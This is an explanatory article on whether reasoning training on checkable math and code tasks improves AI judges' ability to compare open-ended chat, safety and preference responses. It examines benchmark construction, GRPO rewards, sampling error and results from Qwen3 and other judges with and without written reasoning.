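# Whether reasoning training on math and code transfers to judging open-ended responses

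## Background: AI judges, reasoning training and what transfer would mean

An AI judge is a language model that assesses what other models write. It reads a prompt and one or two responses, then gives a score or picks the better response. Developers use judges to rank chatbots, filter training data and supply rewards during training. Many newer judges are built from models trained at length on math and code, where a program can check every answer. That training often makes them better at judging math and code, but researchers disagree about whether it also makes them better at judging advice, conversation or fiction, which have no answer key.

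### What a judge does

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its usual name, LLM-as-a-judge, and described its two basic formats. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it sees one answer and gives it a score, such as 7 out of 10. Pairwise comparison shows small differences that separate scores miss, but the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of models. Ranking ten models on one question by comparing every pair takes 45 comparisons, while single-answer grading takes only ten scores.

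The main argument for AI judges is that human raters are slow and expensive, and nobody knows how to write a simple program that tells a good travel blog post from a dull one. Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4, an OpenAI model, with 58 human raters, mostly graduate students, on open-ended questions. Leaving ties aside, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, while two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. GPT-4 was much worse at judging math. In 20 trials on ten math questions, it accepted a wrong answer 14 times, although in at least one case it could solve the problem when asked separately. When GPT-4 solved each problem first and the researchers put its solution into the judging prompt, the failures fell to three. Early judges were therefore weak in math, a field that reasoning training later improved.

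Judges also differ in whether they explain their judgments. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes scalar reward models from generative ones. A scalar reward model gives each response a separate numerical score, without reasons. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for judges, treats the higher-scoring response as the model's preference. A generative reward model writes an assessment before giving its verdict or score.

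A generative judge can work in either format. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) describes one that grades single answers to open-ended prompts. The judge lists criteria for the prompt, marks each as met ($a_k = 1$) or unmet ($a_k = 0$) with a short rationale, and scores the answer as the weighted average of the marks, $\sum w_k a_k / \sum w_k$. An answer that meets criteria with weights 3 and 2 but misses one with weight 1 scores 5/6. The dispute over reasoning training is almost entirely about generative judges, because a scalar model has no written reasoning to improve.

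### Rewarding answers that a program can check

Reasoning training makes a model write out long reasoning before it answers. One method is distillation, in which the model learns to imitate text that another, usually stronger, model wrote. The other is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and a reward makes the good ones more likely.

The reward used to train chat assistants traditionally came from a reward model fitted to human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, for a simpler scheme. A verification function replaces the reward model and gives a fixed reward if the answer is correct and nothing otherwise. The scheme requires a checkable task ("verifiable" in most papers), meaning one whose answer can be tested with a key, a program or a proof.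 *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of grading criteria, identifies this requirement as the central limit of RLVR, because most real-world tasks have no such test.

Most of the judge studies use one algorithm to turn rewards into learning: Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the model samples a group of $G$ outputs, and each output $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then computes an advantage, which measures how much better the output did than the rest of its group:

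$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

An update raises the probability of every token (word or piece of a word) in outputs with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others. To keep the change small, the algorithm clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability and penalizes the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself. An older method, PPO, needs a second network of about the same size to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a lot of memory. *DeepSeekMath* took its rewards from a trained reward model. Later work, such as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), uses a checker's score of 1 or 0.

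Suppose the prompt asks which of two answers is better, the correct verdict is A, and the model samples five assessments.

| Sampled verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.82 |
| A | 1 | +0.82 |
| B | 0 | −1.22 |
| A | 1 | +0.82 |
| B | 0 | −1.22 |

The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. Training makes the three assessments that ended in A more likely, including their reasoning, and the two that ended in B less likely. If only one of the five had been right, its advantage would have been +2 and that of each wrong one −0.5, so training strongly reinforces a rare success on a hard pair. If all five had been right, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the pair. Pairs of medium difficulty are therefore the useful ones. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, kept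 only comparisons that their model got right in two to six of eight attempts.

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewards its judge with 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, while *RM-R1* uses 1 and −1. The formula gives the same advantages for both schemes, so the difference in reward size matters little.

### How judging becomes a checkable task

The example assumed that somebody knew the correct verdict. That is easy to arrange for a math problem. Two love poems don't seem to have a correct verdict, so someone has to supply one by labeling the pair.

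A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, two responses $y_a$ and $y_b$, and a label $l$ that marks one of them as better. The judge writes its reasoning and ends with a predicted label $\hat{l}$. The checker gives a reward if $\hat{l}$ matches $l$, so it doesn't have to assess the responses itself. RLVR can therefore be used on open-ended tasks, which have no single right answer (papers call them "non-verifiable" or "subjective"). The reliability of the reward then depends on where the label came from.

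Some labels record a fact, such as whether an answer is correct. In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) sampled answers to questions with known solutions, checked them with a rule-based checker, and paired right answers with wrong ones. Such a label is wrong only if the checker has a bug.

Other labels record a flaw that the researchers built in. For chat prompts, Whitehouse and colleagues had a model alter a user's request and answer the altered version, then used that answer as the worse response to the original request. No person compared the two responses to assign the label. A judge can often match the label by noticing that one response misses the question.

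Judging open-ended responses also involves taste. Sun and colleagues also trained on human preference pairs from HelpSteer3, with labels from several annotators who agreed. Filtering for agreement makes the labels cleaner but leaves out the cases on which people differ, which are common. Zheng and colleagues measured 81% agreement between raters, so a judge that copied one rater perfectly would still disagree with another on about one vote in five.

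A correct verdict is also weak evidence of sound reasoning, because GRPO rewards the whole text based on its last letter. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen and colleagues trained a judge with a reward only for its verdict. Its accuracy on human-labelled pairs rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, while the accuracy of its judgments on individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A language model produced the reference judgments for the criteria from human comments, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the two measures clearly moved in opposite directions.

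### What transfer would mean

For checkable problems, skill at solving is linked fairly directly to skill at judging. When Sun and colleagues put the correct answer in the prompt, judges of very different strength all reached roughly 95% accuracy. Without the answer, better solvers were on average better judges. But the models still misjudged between 14.9% and 35.2% of the problems they could solve, so being good at solving is not enough to make a model good at judging.

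An open-ended prompt has no solution that a judge can work out and compare with the two responses. Reasoning training could still help if it teaches habits that carry over. Whitehouse and colleagues observed their judge setting out criteria, drafting a reference answer and rechecking its initial assessment, all of which seem as useful for judging a letter of condolence as for judging a solution to an integral. It is unclear whether these habits help when the label records a preference that reasoning can't reveal.

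Transfer means a gain in judging open-ended responses that comes from training on checkable problems alone. Write $A$ for a judge's accuracy, the share of pairs on which its verdict matches the label. The gain on open-ended pairs, set against the gain on checkable pairs, is then

$$T = \frac{A_{\text{open}}^{\text{after}} - A_{\text{open}}^{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{check}}^{\text{after}} - A_{\text{check}}^{\text{before}}}$$

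The training in between may use problems to solve or labelled solutions to judge, but no labelled pairs from chat, safety or writing.

In an invented example, a judge scores 70% on math and code pairs and 64% on chat pairs before training, then 82% and 67% after training on math problems. The gains are 12 points and 3 points, so $T = 3/12 = 0.25$, and a quarter of the improvement has carried over. If the chat test has only 400 pairs, though, each chat accuracy has a standard error of about 2.4 points, and the 3-point gain may be noise. $T$ can also be large but nearly meaningless when the gain on math and code is small. If that gain were 1 point instead of 12, the same chat gain would give $T = 3$.

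This happens with real data. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, use a close relative of $T$ called the Transferability Index, which is the average relative gain in another field divided by the average relative gain in math, times 100. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on math alone in several ways. A version trained to imitate a teacher's short answers had an index of +741.5 on other reasoning tasks. Its math gain was small, and nearly all of its gain on the other tasks came from one planning test, where its score rose from 10.7 to 69.3.

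Their main comparison is more informative. On tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation and following instructions, the model trained by reinforcement learning had an index of +29.3, and the one that imitated a teacher's long reasoning had −41.2. This is decent evidence that the training method matters and that imitation can damage skills outside math. It is weaker evidence for broad gains, because most of the +29.3 comes from one conversational question-answering test, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2, while instruction-following barely moved (69.2 to 70.0). One test, HaluEval, does involve judging whether a given answer contains made-up content, and the score on it rose from 35.7 to 40.7. But someone can check whether content is made up, and none of the tests requires a model to judge which of two open-ended responses is better.

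### Four readings of a better score on chat

If a judge does better on chat pairs after reasoning training, at least four explanations are possible, and more than one may apply to the same judge.

Real transfer means that the judge learned something from math that also helps it judge chat responses. To show this, a study has to test the same starting model before and after training on checkable problems only, with the same judging prompt and the same amount of written reasoning at test time. The amount of reasoning has to match because a reasoning model usually writes far more before its verdict than an instruct model, which is tuned to follow instructions but has no special training in long reasoning. The extra writing might help even if the training taught the judge nothing about quality.

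The training sets of both *J1* and *RM-R1* mix chat pairs with math pairs. A judge trained on thousands of labelled chat pairs should improve on chat even if the math pairs contribute nothing. Training the same starting model twice, once with the chat pairs and once without, would show how much they contribute. In the invented example, if adding chat pairs raised chat accuracy from 67% to 75%, those pairs would account for eight of the eleven points gained.

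A judge can get better at judging chat by imitating a stronger teacher, without any transfer from math or code. Before any reinforcement learning, the instruct versions of the *RM-R1* judge learn from assessments that stronger models such as OpenAI's o3 wrote to justify the correct label. The student can copy the teacher's idea of a good chat answer from these assessments. To separate imitation from transfer, one could train two students from the same starting model, one on the teacher's assessments of chat pairs and the other only on its assessments of math pairs. If the second student improved on chat, the gain could not come from copied opinions about chat. Another model's preferences can also shape the training without teacher-written assessments. Sun and colleagues use none, but on subjective prompts a separate scalar reward model scores the answers that their judge drafts for itself.

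*Detection of checkable flaws.* Some chat answers contain wrong dates, bad sums or ignored word limits. A judge that got better at catching such errors would score higher on chat pairs even if its sense of tone, tact and style did not improve. The formula would count this as transfer because $T$ would be positive, but the improvement would not help the judge choose between two sound answers. To test for this, researchers can split the chat pairs by whether either response contains an error that someone could look up or compute, then measure the gain in each group. If the gain disappears on pairs without such errors, it came from better error detection.

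## What the chat, safety and preference benchmarks ask a judge to do

Researchers need to know how the test pairs were made to tell whether a judge has become better at detecting errors or at predicting which response people prefer. Most of the published scores for J1 and RM-R1 come from five benchmarks that appeared in 2024: RewardBench, RM-Bench, RMB, PPE and JudgeBench. All five use preference pairs, with the better response labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected", but they differ a great deal in what makes the chosen response better. In some splits (the parts of a benchmark that papers report separately), a program can check which response is better, while in others the label only records that somebody preferred it.

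### Pairs with an answer key

Math and code pairs are the easiest to label. For *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o answer each problem several times, then kept one answer that passed the tests or matched the key and one that failed. The benchmark has 228 code prompts and 529 math prompts. One code prompt asks for a function that rounds to the closest integer, with halves going away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15. The rejected response uses Python's built-in rounding, which turns 14.5 into 14, and running one line of code is enough to show the error.

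The older benchmark, *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), has 1,431 pairs in its reasoning split and 740 in its safety split. Chen and colleagues swap these two totals in the RM-R1 paper. The reasoning split has 447 math pairs and 984 code pairs, with 164 code pairs in each of six programming languages. Many of the code pairs differ by only one or two tokens. The math pairs compare a human reference solution with a model's wrong one, so a judge might get some of them right by recognizing human writing.

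Two benchmarks avoid that shortcut by taking both responses from the same model. *JudgeBench* has 350 pairs written by GPT-4o (154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on math and 42 on coding) and another 270 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It has no chat or safety split, so it can only measure transfer to judging answers that can be checked.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has two halves. The correctness half takes 2,555 prompts from five existing tests of knowledge, math, science, coding and instruction-following. Each prompt has five pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, for 12,775 pairs in all. Frick and colleagues used mistakes that models make on their own because errors planted by researchers may differ from those a judge encounters in practice.

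### Planted errors and missed instructions

The chat split of RM-Bench asks a judge to spot planted factual errors. Liu and colleagues started from a standard set of chat prompts and removed 286 that had nothing to do with factual knowledge, such as "How are you feeling today?" These were also the prompts on which tone would have mattered most. GPT-4o wrote a correct answer to each remaining prompt. The researchers then used a long prompt full of corrupted sentences to make it insert a factual error, and human annotators checked both versions. In one pair, the chosen response explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. The rejected response is almost identical but says "entanglement" instead. A judge who knows some physics, or can look it up, can choose correctly without relying on taste.

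The RM-Bench paper gives the size of its chat split as 183 prompts in the text but 129 in the table of statistics. The paper's chat accuracies fit 183, but later work seems to use the smaller set. *AdaJudge* (2026) counts about 1,330 prompts in the whole benchmark, which matches the total with 129 chat prompts.

RewardBench's chat-hard split has 456 pairs, and 419 of them come from LLMBar, an earlier test of whether a judge notices that a response has missed the instruction. In about half of the LLMBar pairs, the rejected response answers a similar but different prompt. For example, a user might ask how to clean a kettle with vinegar, and the judge would compare a plain, adequate method with a polished guide to cooking with vinegar. The judge can choose correctly just by rereading the question. The remaining 37 pairs are closer to ordinary quality judgments, each pairing an answer rated 7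 or 8 with one rated 5 or 6.

### Refusals

Safety pairs usually consist of a refusal and an answer. In one RM-Bench prompt, the user asks how to bomb an enemy base in the video game Battlefield 3. The chosen response explains the tactics, and the rejected one declines to help. In another, the user asks how to get around a bank's security system, and the chosen response is the refusal. The two responses are easy to tell apart, so the only difficulty is deciding whether the request is harmful. That decision depends on a rule about what models should refuse. The rule is open to dispute, but most of these prompts are not borderline cases.

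In RewardBench, 490 of the 740 safety labels favor the refusal and 250 favor the answer. In RM-Bench, the label favors the refusal for 284 of the 441 safety prompts and the answer for the other 157.

### Scores and votes

The plain chat split of RewardBench has 358 pairs, which Lambert and colleagues checked by hand. Most pair a strong model's answer with a weak model's, or an answer rated 9 or 10 with one rated much lower. The chosen response may be better because it is correct, more thorough or better written, and often it is all three. The split is also too easy to show much improvement, because 18 of the 20 leading open models in the original paper already scored above 90%.

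In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) covered a much wider range of requests. They sorted real user prompts into 37 scenarios for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness, collected answers from 14 models, and formed more than 18,000 pairs. To produce the labels, GPT-4 listed five features of a good answer to each prompt, then scored every response on a five-point scale. The harmlessness labels reflect more than whether a response refuses, because one of two harmless replies can still be better. For example, a reply to someone who mentions self-harm should also show some care.

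Three people then judged a sample of 200 pairs and agreed with GPT-4 on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. A judge that imitates GPT-4 well could therefore outscore one that shares these people's preferences exactly. RMB also has a stricter test, in which the judge must place one winner above every loser in a list. If its errors were independent, a judge that is right in 80% of single comparisons would pass a list with three losers only about half the time ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$).

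The preference half of PPE comes closest to recording taste. It contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people give two anonymous models the same prompt and choose the better response. Whitehouse and colleagues give its size as 10,200, probably because the accuracy calculation excludes ties. No one recorded the users' reasons. A vote can reflect a friendlier tone, a neater layout or a correct calculation, and 2,564 of the prompts are about math.

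The table ranks the splits from most to least checkable. The order of the middle rows is debatable, but the placement of the top and bottom rows is fairly clear.

| Split | Size | Basis of the label | What a judge has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench reasoning | 1,431 pairs | Reference solution or working code | Find the mistake |
| RM-Bench math and code | 757 prompts | Answer key or tests | Solve the problem or run the code |
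| PPE correctness | 12,775 pairs | Answer key or tests | Solve the problem or run the code |
| JudgeBench | 350 pairs | Answer key or tests | Solve the problem or run the code |
| RM-Bench chat | 129 prompts | Planted factual error | Check the fact |
| RewardBench chat-hard | 456 pairs | Mostly a missed instruction | Reread the prompt |
| RewardBench safety | 740 pairs | Rule about refusals | Decide whether the request is harmful |
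| RM-Bench safety | 441 prompts | Rule about refusals | Decide whether the request is harmful |
| RewardBench chat | 358 pairs | Stronger model or higher rating | Notice errors and general quality |
| RMB | Over 18,000 pairs | GPT-4's scores | Weigh the answers as GPT-4 would |
| PPE preference | 16,038 votes, with ties | One user's choice | Predict what the user liked |

None of the five removes errors from both responses so that only quality is left, as WritingPreferenceBench later did for creative writing.

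### Why chat-hard and safety gains are weak evidence of taste

A gain on Chat-hard does not by itself show transfer to open-ended judging, because only the 37 rated pairs, 8.1% of the split, involve a general judgment of quality. A judge that went from getting all of them wrong to getting all of them right would gain 8.1 points. Any larger gain must come partly from LLMBar pairs, where careful reading is enough. Training on math could plausibly teach careful reading, which is useful but closer to error detection than to taste.

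Annotators in Zhou and colleagues' study agreed with only 72.4% of chat-hard's labels, compared with 89.1% for RewardBench's safety pairs. This disagreement doesn't make chat-hard a test of taste, because much of the gap probably comes from people choosing the polished wrong answer, a mistake the adversarial pairs were designed to induce.

A judge's safety score can rise without its judgment improving. A judge that always prefers the refusal gets 490 of RewardBench's 740 safety pairs right, or 66%, while one that always prefers the answer gets 34%. Training that only made a permissive judge more cautious could therefore raise the score by as much as 32 points. To rule this out, a study has to report accuracy on harmful and harmless requests separately. If accuracy rises on harmful requests and falls on harmless ones, the judge has mostly just become more inclined to prefer refusals.

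### Right in both orders

Judges that compare two responses often favor the one in a particular position. Position-consistent accuracy guards against this by showing each pair twice, with the responses swapped, and counting it only if both verdicts are right:

$$A_{\text{pc}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i^{ab}\, c_i^{ba}$$

Here $c_i^{ab}$ is 1 if the judge is right about pair $i$ in the first order and 0 otherwise, and $c_i^{ba}$ is the same for the swapped order. *JudgeBench* also counts a pair as correct if one verdict is right and the other is a tie.

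A judge that always picks the first response scores 50% when the order is random, but 0% when it must be right in both orders to get credit for a pair. A judge that guesses at random each time scores 25% under that rule. Whitehouse and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right on 67.4% of JudgeBench pairs in one order and 42.3% in the other, but on only 32.3% in both.

Removing position bias can therefore look like an improvement in judging. Suppose a judge can identify the better response in 40% of pairs and picks the first response in the rest. It scores 70% when the order is random, but 40% when it must be right in both orders. If training makes it guess the same response in both orders, instead of the same position, its random-order score stays at 70% and its score for being right in both orders rises to 70%, even though it can still identify the better response in only 40%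 of pairs.

Whitehouse and colleagues report consistent accuracy for JudgeBench but single-order accuracy for PPE, RewardBench and RM-Bench. Measuring transfer by dividing a gain on PPE's preference votes by a gain on JudgeBench would therefore mix two metrics and could make transfer look smaller than it is.

### How much 129 prompts can show

Small splits have large sampling errors. If a judge is right on a share $p$ of $n$ independent pairs, the standard error of its accuracy is

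$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{129}} \approx 0.038$$

for 75% accuracy on 129 prompts. That is 3.8 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 67.5% to 82.5%. The difference between two judges with similar accuracy on separate samples of this size would have a standard error of about 5.4 points. At the same accuracy, the standard error is 2.0 points for chat-hard and only 0.4 for the 10,200 votes in PPE.

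RM-Bench has three versions of each chosen and rejected response: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Comparing each chosen version with each rejected one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In three of them, the rejected response has the more elaborate style, and Liu and colleagues call accuracy on these three "hard accuracy". A leading scalar reward model got 80.0% of the same-style chat comparisons right but only 33.9% of the hard ones.

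Nine comparisons for each of 129 prompts make 1,161, which would bring the standard error down to 1.3 points if they were independent. They are not, because all nine turn on the same fact. A judge that confuses superposition with entanglement will probably do so in every style. If $m$ comparisons per prompt have an average correlation $\rho$ and are about equally hard, the standard error becomes

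$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\cdot\frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{m}}$$

With $m = 9$ and $\rho = 0.5$, this gives 2.8 points. The style variants help, but much less than the raw count suggests. It is safer to average the nine results for each prompt and treat the 129 averages as the data.

Testing the same prompts before and after training usually helps more, because prompts that the judge gets right both times, or wrong both times, add no noise to the difference. Let $b$ be the number of pairs that change from wrong to right and $c$ the number that change from right to wrong. The gain is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

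$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{gain}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

A judge that goes from 97 to 103 right answers out of 129 gains 4.7 points. Treating the two results as separate samples gives a standard error of 5.2 points. If ten verdicts went from wrong to right and four from right to wrong, the paired standard error is 2.9 points, and the gain is suggestive but not firm. If six improved and none got worse, it is 1.9 points, and the gain is probably real. If 30 improved and 24 got worse, it is 5.7 points, so pairing does not reduce the error. The accuracies are the same in all three cases, so a reader also needs the counts of verdicts that changed in each direction to judge the gain.

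## The same model judging with and without written reasoning

Some language models have a thinking mode, in which they write out long reasoning before answering, and a non-thinking mode, in which they answer more or less directly. Both modes use the same weights, so testing a judge in both shows what written reasoning adds at the moment of judging. Most of the evidence comes from Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba that has both modes.

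### Gains by type of pair

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen3 models (0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters) on RewardBench, using the same prompt with and without written reasoning. They showed the models each pair of responses in both orders and averaged the results, so a reduction in position bias alone can't raise the score.

The table gives accuracy in percent, without thinking and then with it.

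| Judge | Chat | Chat-hard | Safety | Math and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 64.0 → 83.0 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 47.8 → 48.1 | 51.5 → 70.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.5 → 93.0 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 65.8 → 86.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.1 → 96.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 | 84.2 → 87.7 | 77.1 → 96.1 |

In Jayarao and colleagues' table, thinking added 19 to 21 points on math and code at all three model sizes. The gain on chat-hard was smaller at every size, at 2 points for the smallest model and 19 for the largest. They nevertheless write that chat-hard shows the widest gap between the thinking and non-thinking modes, and they conclude that reasoning matters most for difficult or ambiguous comparisons. Few chat-hard pairs are ambiguous, since a judge can settle most of them by rereading the question.

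The 4B judge's small gain on plain chat may be noise. The published percentages correspond to 716 verdicts, or 358 pairs judged in both orders. Thinking corrected 19 of those verdicts and made 13 correct ones wrong, a net gain of less than one point with a standard error of about 0.8. On chat-hard, it corrected 205 and made 36 wrong, a difference far too large to be chance. The results were similar on a multilingual version of the benchmark, where the 4B judge gained 20 points on math and code and 11 on chat-hard across 23 languages, while its plain chat score stayed at 94%.

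Unlike a judge that already scores 95% on chat, the 0.6B judge had plenty of room to improve, and it gained 19 points on chat, as much as on math and code. This is the study's best sign that reasoning can help in judging ordinary chat answers. But most of these pairs compare a strong model's answer with a weak model's, so the judge could have become better at noticing errors, gaps or clumsy writing, and the score doesn't show which.

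Written reasoning barely improved safety judgments at the two smaller sizes and added 3.5 points at 4B. A written rubric helped much more, bringing the non-thinking 4B judge to 95.3%. Jayarao and colleagues credit the rubric's structure, but they wrote a separate rubric for each subset of the benchmark. The one for dangerous requests states that "the correct behavior is to refuse dangerous requests", which removes the main difficulty of judging a safety pair, deciding whether the request is harmful. The comparison mostly shows that a judge does well on safety when it is told the rule.

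*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to Qwen3-8B and to two more benchmarks, JudgeBench and RewardBench 2. With written reasoning, overall accuracy rose from 70.0% to 78.4% for the 1.7B judge, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the 4B, and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the 8B. The paper plots the gains by domain but doesn't give the numbers. Accuracy improved most on math and coding, relative to the extra computation, while on safety and knowledge questions it improved little and sometimes fell.

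They also read individual judgments and report that reasoning helped when the judge had to verify something. One math problem required counting the factors of 7 in 50!, and without thinking, the judge preferred the solution with the fuller explanation, although it miscounted the contribution of 49. With thinking, the judge counted one factor for each of the seven multiples of 7 up to 50 and a second one for 49, eight in total, and chose the other solution. Reasoning was redundant when the difference between the responses was obvious. When one response attributed Mars's red color to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide, the judge caught the mistake both with and without thinking.

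In the third pattern, reasoning makes the judgment worse, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to irrelevant considerations that enter during long reasoning. Their example is a medical question about testing a patient's sense of vibration, where the judge chose the correct response without thinking and the wrong one with it. The error seems to reflect missing medical knowledge, which more reasoning can't supply, at least as much as irrelevant considerations. With thinking, the judge settled on the wrong option and then preferred the response that had chosen it. Without thinking, it chose correctly for a poor reason, because it accepted three options as correct and preferred the response that committed to one.

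All three examples have a definite right answer. They explain why gains cluster in math and code, but they don't show what reasoning does when both responses are sound and the choice depends on quality.

### Open-ended answers judged by separate criteria

*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) has a separate human label for each criterion, because a single label per pair doesn't show what made the chosen response better. It tests multimodal models as judges, and each prompt asks about an image. The open-ended part has 299 prompts, such as captioning a picture or narrating a comic panel for a blind listener. Its five criteria are completeness, attention to visual detail, factual accuracy, expressiveness and clarity. Three annotators, all doctoral students in computer science, judged each pair on one criterion at a time. The researchers also discarded pairs on which three strong AI judges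 agreed, so the remaining pairs are hard.

The other part has 126 prompts from math, science, coding and visual puzzles. Xiong and colleagues call it verifiable, and the problems are checkable, but the labels are human judgments that are partly matters of opinion. They kept only pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong, then had people compare the reasoning for logic, conciseness and similar qualities.

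The table shows average accuracy per criterion in percent, without thinking and then with it.

| Judge | What changes | Open-ended | Math, science and puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | Mode only | 59.1 → 61.0 | 62.0 → 65.9 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | Mode only | 65.4 → 65.1 | 71.4 → 69.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Mode and training | 54.2 → 60.6 | 56.9 → 70.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Mode and training | 65.5 → 64.9 | 71.4 → 73.9 |

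With written reasoning, both 8B judges gained about half as much on open-ended answers as on the other part. The larger judges lost 0.3 and 0.6 points on open-ended answers, which is too little to count as harm. The open-ended part contains 1,000 judgments. If a fifth of them changed when the judge wrote out its reasoning, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 points, and somewhat more because several judgments concern the same pair. The same calculation for the 425 judgments in the other part gives about 2.2 points, so the 2.5-point gain of Qwen3-VL-32B there is also uncertain.

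The large gains come from the less controlled comparison. Qwen3-VL comes as two separately trained models, Instruct and Thinking, so its 14-point gain mixes the effect of writing more with the effect of different training. InternVL3.5 keeps the same weights and switches modes with a system prompt. Where only the mode changed, the largest gain was 4 points. That gain may be small partly because the judge is prompted for a detailed justification in both modes, so it writes some reasoning even in non-thinking mode.

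Thinking changed how the smaller InternVL judge handled conflicting criteria. In 206 of the open-ended pairs, people preferred one response on one criterion and the other response on another. Thinking raised the share of these pairs on which the judge also split its verdicts from 44.7% to 62.1%. A judge can split its verdicts by guessing, so it is more useful to measure how often it got both sides of a conflict right. That rose from 25.0%, the score expected from independent coin flips, to 32.3%. Reasoning seems to have helped this judge treat expressiveness and accuracy as different questions, though it still got at least one side wrong in most conflicts. The paper doesn't report how thinking affected accuracy on each criterion, so it is unclear whether the 2-point gain in overall accuracy came from checking facts or from judging style.

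### When a ten-token verdict beats reasoning

In the results so far, reasoning helps most with math, but *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found the opposite for many judges. It tested 16 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Thirteen of them judged both with a limit of ten tokens, enough for a one-word answer, and with up to 8,192 tokens for reasoning. The judge read a question, a reference answer and one student solution, and declared the solution correct or incorrect, rather than comparing two responses.

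Quick verdicts were more accurate on math for 8 of the 13 judges. In the Qwen3 family, the effect depends on the starting point. The figures below are simple averages over the three math datasets.

| Judge | Quick verdict | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 75.6% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.3% | 91.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6% | 93.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.4% | 93.8% |

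The other families show the same pattern. All eight judges whose quick verdicts averaged above 94% accuracy became less accurate when they reasoned, and all five below 90% became more accurate. Laddha and colleagues conclude that the type of task, not the judge's capability, determines whether reasoning helps, but their data suggest that capability matters a great deal, at least within math.

Qwen3-4B gained 19 points from thinking on RewardBench's math and code pairs but lost more than 2 on math here, so the choice of model can't explain the conflict. The most likely explanation is that the judge here has a reference answer in its prompt and only has to compare two results, which a capable model can do in one word. RewardBench gives no reference, so the judge has to find the mistake itself.

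Two earlier results support this. Jayarao and colleagues also gave their non-thinking judges a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On math and code, this raised the 4B judge from 77.1% to 85.7%, a gain nearly half as large as the one from thinking. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, judges of very different strength all reached about 95% once they had the correct answer. A direct test would have a judge evaluate the same solutions with and without a reference, and with and without reasoning in each case. If the reference is the cause, reasoning should help only when the reference is missing.

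That would explain why reasoning stops helping, but not why it does harm. One possible cause is a difference in instructions. The quick prompt tells the judge to look only at the final answer, which is all the label records. Attention to the steps can interfere with this simple comparison. A judge that reads them might reject a correct result because the working is poor, and the label would count that as an error. Laddha and colleagues describe the reverse mistake in Qwen2.5-3B, an older model that lost 8.5 points on math. It followed a student's plausible steps and accepted a wrong result.

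The token budget is a weaker explanation. The quick judges had only ten tokens, which left no room for reasoning, while the non-thinking judges in *Reasoning Is Not Free* still wrote a short explanation. The quick judges should therefore have been at a greater disadvantage, yet they won. The 8,192-token limit doesn't seem to be the problem either, because the strongest judges almost always produced a readable verdict within it. Laddha and colleagues did not test budgets in between, so judges given a few hundred tokens might do better than those in either setting.

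Problem difficulty explains little of the loss from written reasoning. If reasoning hurt because the problems were too easy, the loss should be largest on GSM8K, which has grade-school problems, and smallest on MATH, which has competition problems. For Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B and Microsoft's Phi-4, the average loss was 1.2 points on GSM8K and 0.7 on MATH. It was 5.5 points on GSM-Plus, which alters the GSM8K problems to test whether models cope with changes, so something about the altered problems matters more than their difficulty.

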